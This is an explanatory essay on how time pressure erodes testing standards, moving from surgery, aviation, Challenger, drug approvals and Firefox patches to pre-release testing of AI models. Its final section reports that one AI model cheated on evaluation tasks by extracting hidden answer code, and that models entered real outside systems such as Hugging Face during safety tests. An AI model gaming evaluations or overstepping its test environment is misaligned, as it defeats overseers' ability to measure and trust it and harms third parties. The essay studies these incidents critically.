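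Programmes that change how teams work provide somewhat better evidence. The US Veterans Health Administration spent two months preparing each hospital, trained its surgical staff for a day and then coached them every quarter for a year. Staff learned to challenge each other about risks and to hold briefings and debriefings guided by a checklist. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) found that deaths fell by 18 percent in the 74 hospitals that had the training and by 7 percent in 34 that had not yet had it. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, so the early ones may have had keener staff or better management. But the study had a comparison group, which the original checklist study lacked.

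Scotland introduced the WHO checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) covers 6.8 million surgical admissions from 2000 to 2014. The death rate was almost flat before the checklist was introduced, fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year during the introduction and fell more slowly afterwards. The death rate among patients who had no surgery did not improve similarly, so better hospital care in general is a less likely explanation. The programme promoted other safety practices at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the checklist.

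One children's surgical department made more modest additions. According to ECRI (2014), a patient safety organization, the hospital let staff adapt the list, spelled out what each item meant and set up a safety council. It also put a nurse in charge of the checklist. Staff had previously assumed, without being told, that the surgeon would lead it, and a surgeon in charge can discourage others from speaking up. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen, 2021) reports that a hospital in Adelaide raised use of the checklist from 3.5 to 63 percent through five rounds of changing the process and measuring the result. So execution can improve a great deal, although a rise in use doesn't show that fewer patients came to harm.

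Newer reviews have not settled how much the checklist itself achieves. *Safety of surgery*, an assessment of the published meta-analyses, began with 28 articles and found only three suitable for detailed appraisal. Introducing a checklist is still reasonable, since it costs little and the better-run programmes had good results, but there is much less reason to expect those results from the form alone.

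### The check that the pilots skipped

On the evening of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its controls locked. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an antenna and caught fire in a ravine, and all seven people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the investigation in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

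The G-IV has a "gust lock", which holds the control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them while the aircraft is parked. The crew should release it before starting the engines. After the start, a pilot should move the elevators, ailerons and rudder fully in each direction, which would immediately reveal that the lock was still on. The crew did neither, and the cockpit recorder picked up no mention of a checklist between boarding and takeoff. When the captain found that the controls wouldn't move, the crew tried to release the lock. They could still have stopped on the pavement if they had instead braked and cut the power within about 11 seconds.

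A data recorder on the aircraft held data from the previous nine months of flights. In 176 takeoffs, including the last one, the two pilots carried out 2 complete control checks and 16 partial ones.

Nobody had noticed, even though the company had passed two safety audits. The second, in 2012, confirmed that its checklists matched the manufacturer's manual and that the pilots' yearly simulator tests covered proper use of checklists. The auditors didn't observe a flight because none was scheduled while they were there. The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and made wilfully ignoring procedures grounds for dismissal, but the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing it, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The data that would have exposed them was on a removable card in the aircraft, and the company had no programme for reading it.

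The aircraft had another safeguard, a mechanism that was supposed to stop the throttles from moving more than about 6 degrees while the gust lock was on, too little for a takeoff. Tests on nine other G-IVs after the crash showed that the throttles could move three to four times that far. The US aviation regulator had approved the mechanism after reviewing engineering drawings, and nobody had tested whether it worked on the aircraft.

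The NTSB suspected that these pilots might not be unusual and asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015.

| Control check before takeoff | Bedford crew | All flights in the NBAA data |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1% | 82% |
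| Partial | 9% | 16% |
| None | 90% | 2% |

Very few crews omitted the check altogether, as this one did. Partial checks were common, but some of the lapses may have been minor, because a check counted as partial even if the pilot only moved one control surface slightly less than the required distance.

The 2 percent, or 2,923 flights, also doesn't show how many crews behaved like the one at Bedford. Five crews that flew and skipped the check as often as the Bedford crew could account for all of those flights over three years, or hundreds of crews might each have forgotten the check a few times. The true rate in business aviation could be higher, because only about 1 percent of operators had a programme for monitoring their flight data, and those were probably the more careful ones.

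The crash had little lasting effect on other crews. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80 percent before the crash and 1.47 percent after it, but was back at about 2 percent by the end of 2015. The decline may have begun before the crash, since the share was 6.29 percent in January 2013. The share of flights with an incomplete or missing check barely changed after the NTSB's final report, from 17.66 percent before it to 17.58 percent in the three months after.

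### Decay, or a poor start?

Delivery pressure doesn't explain the Bedford crash very well. The aircraft had been parked for almost six hours before its passengers returned, and the NTSB found no sign that the pilots were tired. The NTSB suggests that the pilots came to see the check as unimportant because it had never revealed a fault, and that nobody corrected them because almost no other pilots flew the aircraft.

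The pilots may once have been more careful. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain a few times several years earlier said the captain did a complete control check before every flight, though from memory and not from the list. If so, the pilots stopped using the written checklist before they stopped doing the check. But the captain may have been more careful in front of an outsider, and the recorded data begin only nine months before the crash, when the pilots had already almost stopped doing the check.

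In surgery, the evidence points more towards checklists being poorly followed from the start. Even in the original study, teams missed a step for many patients in the first months, when attention was at its highest. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that teams at a children's hospital often missed individual items, and blamed how the hospital had introduced the checklist.

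The sign-out also seems to be weak almost everywhere. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, visited operating rooms in Basel two years after the checklist was introduced and found that adherence was 96 to 100 percent for the time-out but only 22 percent for the sign-out. *Comparing compliance* explains the difference by noting that the time-out comes just before the first cut, while no particular event prompts the sign-out. This is a better explanation than general decay, which should have weakened both steps. By the sign-out, the operation is over and people are starting to leave, so the checklist's design is probably part of the cause.

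However, most of these studies observed each hospital only once, so they can't rule out that its teams did better earlier. Reminders and occasional observation may be enough for a team that used to do the check properly, but if the team never did, the hospital has to introduce the checklist again, with training and a clear decision about who leads it. To tell these cases apart, a hospital would need to observe a sample of operations soon after introducing the checklist and again a year or two later, because the signed forms could show the same high completion rate both times.

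## How a temporary cut becomes the normal standard

An organization can detect a decline in its testing only if it uses the same standard each time it checks. But many organizations judge their work by what they have recently been doing, so the standard can fall along with the practice without anyone deciding to lower it. Suppose a payment team normally tests a new version for twenty days but manages only sixteen in one bad month. If nothing goes wrong, whoever plans the next release may well allow nineteen days instead of the original twenty.

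### A bank that got used to hurrying

*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) studies this process using a mathematical model of a lending centre at a large British retail bank. Oliva and Sterman fitted the model to the centre's records and to what they learned from interviews and observation. Like testing, the centre's work took a lot of labour, and outsiders could not easily see its quality.

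When more loan applications arrive than the staff can handle, the model allows several responses. Managers can hire people, but recruiting and training take months. Staff can work overtime, which helps until tiredness slows them down and some leave. They can also spend less time on each customer, which relieves the pressure at once.

Cutting corners also hides the staff shortage. If staff keep up with the queue by giving each customer less time, managers see no backlog and have less reason to hire. Meanwhile, the staff's idea of how long a customer needs drifts towards the time they have been giving. Managers then use the shorter time to calculate how many people they need, conclude that they have enough, and have no slack when the next busy period arrives. A temporary shortage can therefore permanently lower the standard. The bank also loses revenue because hurried staff sell fewer loans.

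Oliva and Sterman found that the standard fell towards recent practice over months, but they found no sign that it rose again when staff had more time. A standard that adjusted equally in both directions could recover in quiet periods. However, the evidence comes from a single centre, and the researchers inferred the standard from staff behaviour instead of measuring it directly.

### An illustration with testing days

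A much simpler model than the one fitted to the bank illustrates how quickly this can add up. For each release, the team skips a share *c* of the testing that the current standard requires. The standard then moves towards what the team did, closing a share *a* of the gap. If the standard is *S* days, the gap is *cS* days, and the next standard is *S* − *acS*, or *S*(1 − *ac*), days.

When *c* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.25, a 20-day standard shrinks by 5 percent with every release. If outsiders set a fixed standard, *a* is zero and the standard stays at 20 days.

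| Release | Standard (days) | Testing done (days) | Testing done if outsiders fix the standard (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| 11 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |

After ten releases the standard is down to 12 days, and the next release gets 9.6 days of testing, less than half the original 20. But a manager who compares each release with the current standard will see the same 20 percent shortfall every time and may conclude that testing is stable. If the pressure then stops completely, the team goes back to 12 days of testing, because nobody asks for 20 anymore.

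The bank's one-way standard makes a large difference when busy and quiet periods alternate. Suppose releases alternate between 20 percent less testing than the standard and 20 percent more. After ten releases, a standard that adjusts equally in both directions is still 19.8 days, while one that only moves down is 15.5 days.

The illustration assumes that the team cuts a fifth of the current standard every time. If the team always has 16 days, the standard settles close to 16 and the decline stops. The decline continues only if the available time also shrinks, which happens when planners use the lower standard to decide how many testers to hire or when to promise delivery. Holding the standard fixed from outside doesn't provide the missing four days, but it keeps the shortfall visible so that someone can still ask about it.

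### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the process that led NASA to launch as the normalization of deviance. People in an organization get used to a departure from what they originally expected until they no longer see it as one.

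Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings at all. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They ran tests and calculations, concluded that the ring would still seal with considerably more damage, and accepted the risk. When similar damage appeared on later flights, it alarmed them less because they had seen it before. After gas burned through one ring and damaged its backup on a 1985 flight, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches. The manager of the booster project then waived the constraint for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

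Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. In her account, schedule pressure acted indirectly, by shaping how much doubt everyone considered reasonable. *Challenger* is an awkward example of erosion because engineers had written a safety justification for flying with damaged seals. But that justification relied partly on the safe return of earlier flights, which is weak evidence. Even with a 4 percent chance of disaster on each flight, the shuttles would have had a 38 percent chance of completing the 24 flights they made before the accident.

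### Drift towards the boundary of safe work

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organization's work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond one, the organization goes bankrupt; beyond another, the staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers ask for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

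People often can't see where the safety boundary is, and good protection can make it harder to see. If the payment system has an automatic limit on refunds, a team can skip its refund test for a year without overpaying a customer. Meanwhile, another team may remove the limit because the refund test seems to make it unnecessary. Each shortcut is safe only as long as the other protection works, and each team might not know what the other has done. Rasmussen therefore thought it more useful to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it than to campaign against individual shortcuts.

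Both accounts can be criticized for explaining accidents with hindsight. After an accident, investigators search the records and usually find a series of small concessions leading up to it. They seldom examine organizations that made similar concessions and had no accident, so they can't tell how dangerous the concessions were. Rasmussen's model is also hard to refute, because a shortcut that has caused no accident may not have reached the boundary yet. Vaughan reconstructed what NASA's engineers knew at the time, which reduces the effect of hindsight, but she chose a case that ended in disaster.

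The *Challenger* decision shows how leaving out uneventful cases can mislead. Before the shuttle launched in near-freezing temperatures, managers reviewed the temperatures of only the earlier flights with O-ring damage. They saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the undamaged flights and found damage on only 3 of 20 flights with the joints at about 19 °C or warmer, compared with all 4 of those at about 17 °C or colder.

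### Drugs approved before a deadline

Drug regulators record every approval, whether or not the drug later causes harm, so researchers can compare hurried decisions with unhurried ones. In 1992, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) target times for reviewing new drugs, now six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline as for other drugs. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been modest or very large.

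FDA officials disputed the data. KFF Health News reported that Carpenter acknowledged mistakes the FDA had pointed out but said the agency's own records also contained errors. In the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so correcting the dates of a few could change the result considerably.

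Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues followed up with a longer period of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggest that the harm comes from rushing the end of a review, when officials settle a drug's label and decide how to tell doctors about its risks. An agency can expect a quick and certain penalty for missing a deadline, whereas a poor decision may harm its reputation only years later, if at all.

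*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reported that the follow-up also contained data errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting both, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli and Lanthier had also signed the FDA's earlier objection, so the critics, like Carpenter, had a stake in the answer. In 2017, Schick, Miller and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that most of the easily quantified information from a drug's review did not predict serious problems later. They infer that reviewers might not have been able to avoid these problems with the data available.

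*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a study by another group, supports Carpenter's side. It followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, of which 32 percent later had a safety event such as a withdrawal or a new warning. Drugs approved near the deadline had these events at 1.90 times the rate of other drugs (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of the others, so a short review is not dangerous in itself.

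Both results could arise because reviewers approve the straightforward drugs early and are still debating the doubtful ones when the deadline arrives. The doubtful drugs would then have more problems even if the deadline didn't affect the quality of the review. Comparing drugs by approval date can't easily separate this explanation from a real effect of the deadline on review quality.

#### The December rush

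Deadlines that no law imposes avoid part of this difficulty. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators granted 18.64 percent of them in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so an official quota would not explain a rush in December. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before the new year.

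Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The difference was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December. In the American data, the main result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance once adjusted for the disease and the year, though it was clearer in Europe. The number of reports depends on how many people take a drug, but adjusting for this in the American data did not remove the difference.

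The researchers also checked whether December's drugs were harder to judge, and found that they were no more novel than others, either chemically or in how they worked. Drugs submitted to the FDA at a time that made them due in December did not have more adverse effects either, which counts against the idea that companies time risky applications for a busy month. But this result also counts a little against the main theory. If reviewing a drug in December made it more dangerous, the drugs due then should have had somewhat more adverse effects, unless few of them kept to the timetable. The difference may therefore lie partly in which drugs regulators decide to push through at the end of the year.

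Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. The lower figure is based on 77 drugs approved each December, with about 240 extra adverse-event reports per drug, 7.6 percent of which involve a death. It assumes that the drug caused every reported death, although a report is only evidence of a suspicion. The estimate also doesn't count patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

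One remedy they suggest would be easy to adapt to software. A drug approved just before the end of the year would wait in a "holding tank" for a final check in early January, when nobody is rushing to finish pending work. A payment team could similarly recheck any waiver it grants on the afternoon of a release, but to prevent harm it would have to do so before the software reached customers.

These studies are less open to the objection about hindsight than the accident histories are, because they include the drugs that caused no trouble. But they compare decisions made before a deadline with other decisions, and don't show whether regulators who hurry one December demand less evidence the next year.

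### Urgent patches at Mozilla

The makers of Firefox have a formal way to shorten testing. At the time of the study, a change normally spent six weeks in each of three versions of the browser, called Nightly, Aurora and Beta, before it reached ordinary users. A developer could ask to "uplift" an urgent change, or move it directly into a later version, so that it missed six weeks of testing for every stage it skipped. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) examined 7,267 such requests over two years.

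| Version that received the change | Uplifted changes that caused a new fault | Median size of faulty changes | Median size of clean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 8.8% | 155 lines | 34 lines |
| Beta | 8.3% | 141 lines | 32 lines |
| Release | 7.9% | 108 lines | 27 lines |

The study gives no fault rate for changes that went through all the stages, so we can't tell from these figures whether uplifting made faults more likely. The figures may also be too low. The researchers read a random sample of 459 changes uplifted to Beta and found that 132 of them, or 29 percent, had caused faults, which is hard to reconcile with 8.3 percent.

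Uplifting is not necessarily erosion, because delay can also do harm. Many of the changes fixed crashes or security holes that users would otherwise have been exposed to for weeks while the fix went through the normal stages. A release manager who had not reviewed the change decided on each request. The managers told Castelluccio and colleagues that they became stricter as a release approached. After the middle of the Beta period, they accepted only fixes for severe problems, such as frequent crashes or serious security holes. In Rasmussen's terms, this strictness pushes back from the safety boundary when the pressure towards it is greatest.

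The managers did not foresee every risk, though. They were surprised that fixes for crashes and security holes often caused new faults, and suspected that urgency had lowered the quality of the fixes. They were also surprised that changes by experienced developers were more likely to be faulty. One manager guessed that experienced people get the hardest problems, saying "if you call in the big guns, then it's a warning sign". The researchers suggest that managers may also look less carefully at the work of people they trust.

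### The test that Boeing did not run

On 20 December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station for the first time, without a crew. The capsule read the time from its rocket too early, which set its mission clock wrong by about eleven hours. After the capsule separated from the rocket, its software acted as if the flight had reached a later stage and used so much fuel that the capsule couldn't reach the station. While it was in orbit, engineers found and fixed another software fault that might have made a discarded section of the spacecraft hit the capsule on the way home. The capsule landed safely.

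Boeing had tested the software in separate pieces. It had not run the whole flight from launch to docking as a single test, which would have taken more than a day. One test joined the capsule's software to the rocket's but stopped at the point where the capsule separates from the rocket. Boeing's programme manager later said that running it a few minutes longer would have revealed the clock error. The company set aside 410 million dollars to repeat the mission.

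A joint review team from NASA and Boeing found that design and coding mistakes had introduced the faults and that testing should have caught them. Its 80 recommendations included an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much real flight hardware as possible. NASA's published summaries of the review do not attribute the missing test to schedule or cost. The programme manager denied that his team had consciously taken a shortcut and said they had thought it more logical to test the mission in pieces.

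Schedule pressure can't be ruled out, because the programme was already years late and NASA kept the full list of recommendations confidential to protect Boeing's commercial information. But nothing in the public findings shows that Boeing once required an end-to-end test and gradually gave it up. The case is weaker evidence of a drifting standard than of how a plausible testing plan can leave out a dangerous connection between two systems.

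## Time, access and working conditions for testing AI models before release

AI developers have much shorter cycles than Boeing had with Starliner, which took years to reach its first flight. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in the summer and autumn of 2026. Testers had to examine each model before its release, and they often have to start while the developer is still changing it.

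### From a trained model to a release

While training a model, a developer saves intermediate versions called checkpoints. Its staff run pre-deployment evaluations on some of these and usually on the final version. Outside organizations may also get access. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and probing by specialists who try the model on tasks from their field.

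The results then go to whoever advises on the release. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which compares the results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that the group had found its o3 and o4-mini models below the "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. The developer normally publishes a system card when it releases the model.

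An evaluation by METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, gives an idea of the work involved. In November 2025, METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. Using estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person, it calculated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take such a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours.

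METR's staff then looked for reasons why the number might be badly wrong. They read many failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint and found that some of the tasks were broken. Leaving out seven of these raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. They also tried running the model with OpenAI's agent software instead of METR's, but could not complete an exact comparison during the assessment. On other points, METR accepted OpenAI's assurances without verifying them, for example that OpenAI had shared every technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.

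A computer can run the 170 tasks overnight if it has enough capacity. People have to read the failed attempts and repair tasks, so a short testing window probably limits this work more than it limits the runs.

### How long testers get

The best-known claim about shrinking test periods comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" in the title came from a current tester. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

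In July 2024, the Washington Post had similarly written that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said publicly that it had evaluated o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent software. It said more effort would probably have produced higher scores. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

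| Date | What was tested | Time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | GPT-4 | Six months | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | About a week | Anonymous employees |
| Late summer 2024 | OpenAI's o1 models | About ten days | METR, for its own tests |
| April 2025 | o3 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Anonymous testers |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | "Relatively short" | METR, for its own tests |
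| February–March 2026 | AI agents in use inside four companies | Four-week assessment window | METR |
| July 2026 | New frontier models in general | In some cases days instead of weeks | Anonymous testers |

All the figures of a week or less come from anonymous sources. Testers usually sign confidentiality agreements, so anonymity doesn't make the figures false. METR (2026) puts evaluation timelines in its most restricted category of information, open only to the researchers directly involved. But testers unhappy with their deadline have more reason to talk to a journalist than testers who had enough time.

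The figures also measure different things. OpenAI has described GPT-4's six months as time spent making the model safer and more aligned, which includes fixing problems as well as testing for them, while METR's ten days cover only one outside group's access to the o1 models. Comparing six months with "days" therefore overstates the decline, perhaps by a lot. The four weeks in 2026 come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and no release depended on the result.

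Calendar days are a poor measure of testing effort. In Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment, five hurried testers found more defects than one unhurried tester. An AI developer can likewise put more people on a shorter test. A small update to a model that testers already know should also need less time than a new generation of model.

Even the end of the testing window can be hard to date. *GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a release spread over several weeks, at first only to users approved by the White House. METR (2026) tested one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its report lists the access that OpenAI provided but not how long it lasted. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) dates the UK AI Security Institute's access to an early snapshot of one Anthropic model from 22 September 2025 but gives no end date.

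There is decent evidence that some testers have had too little time, but much weaker evidence for any particular rate of decline. In the o1 case, one of the clearer ones, METR could not in the time it had confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do, partly because so many of their failures looked fixable. A developer needs such a limit to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold.

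### Access, computing power and goodwill

Testing time is only useful if testers can run the model enough. Axios reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach the connection's usage cap.

METR's figures from November 2025 can be used to estimate how long testing would take under such a cap. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so one attempt at each of 170 tasks could use 5.4 billion tokens. At a million tokens a minute, those attempts would take almost four days. If four testers shared the connection equally, each would need about fifteen days to run the same set.

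METR also found that the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. With that budget, the same run would take about 14 hours, or two and a half days on the shared connection. A rushed tester could save a lot of time with the smaller budget and lose little. But METR knew this only because it had tried the larger budget, and the next model may benefit more from the extra tokens.

Harder tests also cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find serious flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company answered that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

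Outside testers usually have no right to testing time, access or particular working conditions. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence on developers. The list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* fits his account. METR worked with the developer on 12 of the 15 entries. The other three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR didn't need permission to test them, but it could only start once they were public.

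METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free computing that the companies provide. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says they did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

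Testers have nevertheless gained deeper access, though complaints about time tend to obscure this. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* says that the early pilots with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and that nobody formally expected the pilots to inform the decision to release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the final version, a second version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI.

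Even with better access, METR could not reliably estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR trusted neither figure and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the general trend. More time might have helped METR write tasks that are harder to cheat on, but that research would take more than an extra week.

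Some critics have a different worry about independence. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) adds that AI researchers and evaluators draw on a shared pool of funders, while OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public and face pressure to keep improving their models. Evaluators may be too severe if they belong to a movement worried about AI, or too lenient if they need a company's goodwill. Neither article shows that either bias made a particular result wrong.

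### Can automation make up for a shorter window?

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times deserves to be taken seriously, because some tests now cover more cases than a human team could have checked by hand in six months in 2023. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated its behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

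How much time automation saves depends on what else the evaluation needs. Suppose an evaluation takes ten days, six for running tasks and four for people to read the results and repair broken tests. If automation makes the runs ten times faster, the whole evaluation still takes 4.6 days. If the developer allows only three, some of the human work won't get done unless it adds staff or automates some of the reading too. METR already automates a little of the reading by using an AI monitor to find suspected cheating, although people then rescore the clear cases.

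The more damaging part of the Financial Times report concerned tests that OpenAI had apparently not run. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests involve training a model further on custom data to see what a determined user could get out of it, which requires outside experts and computing power. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a specially trained GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such training and that it documents its methods openly. That may be so, but running the other tests faster does not replace this one. The missing results are also better evidence than the anonymous complaints, since anyone can check the safety report.

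Developers can also test checkpoints during training, which leaves less to do at the end. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to rely on checkpoints for safety tests, while OpenAI said the ones it tested were nearly identical to the released models. That may have been true of those checkpoints, but the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that it first tested and the final one. Testing early is a safe way to save time only if someone repeats enough of the tests on the final version to notice such a gap.

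Early testing can save time, but Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, gave a better argument for it on X. He wrote that a capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. If he is right, a long testing window just before launch would come too late to prevent such harm, and developers should spread outside testing over the whole of training.

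Review can also continue after publication. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is dated 11 February 2026, and METR (2026) published its outside review on 12 March. By then METR had received a revised version of the report, which it expected Anthropic to make public. METR could take a month because no launch depended on its review, so the review could not delay a launch.

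### Late and missing system cards

Writing up the tests also takes time, and a developer can release the model before the write-up is finished. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the March version was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

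OpenAI's reason has some merit, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested is unlikely to add much danger. Google's is less convincing, since people were already using the model. Each developer decided which label applied to its own model, and a company in a hurry could call almost any early release experimental.

OpenAI has published system cards on time for more recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) is dated 18 November, a day before the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). METR published its evaluation of the model on launch day, whereas its report on GPT-4o came out almost three months after that model's release. Readers still can't tell from a card's publication date whether the testers had enough time.

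### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios says they did so autonomously during safety testing. It reports the breach alongside the complaints about short testing windows but does not say that haste caused it.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) traces them to a misconfiguration that connected the test environment to the internet, although the instructions told the models they were in a simulation. Anthropic also blames the models for discounting signs that their surroundings were real and recklessly continuing the task. A rushed team is more likely to misconfigure something,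 but it is speculation that haste caused this error. An extra week of testing with the same connection would have left the models online for longer.

Meta also disclosed that one of its models got into another company's systems during a test. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the laboratories for reporting these events, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

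#### More access for outsiders

The incidents changed what the companies were willing to offer. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026) describes an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on competitors to accept third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Evaluators with that access would not have to fit their work into the days before a launch.

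OpenAI's first programme, announced in November, is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that staff from four organizations will become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks these conversations matter because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

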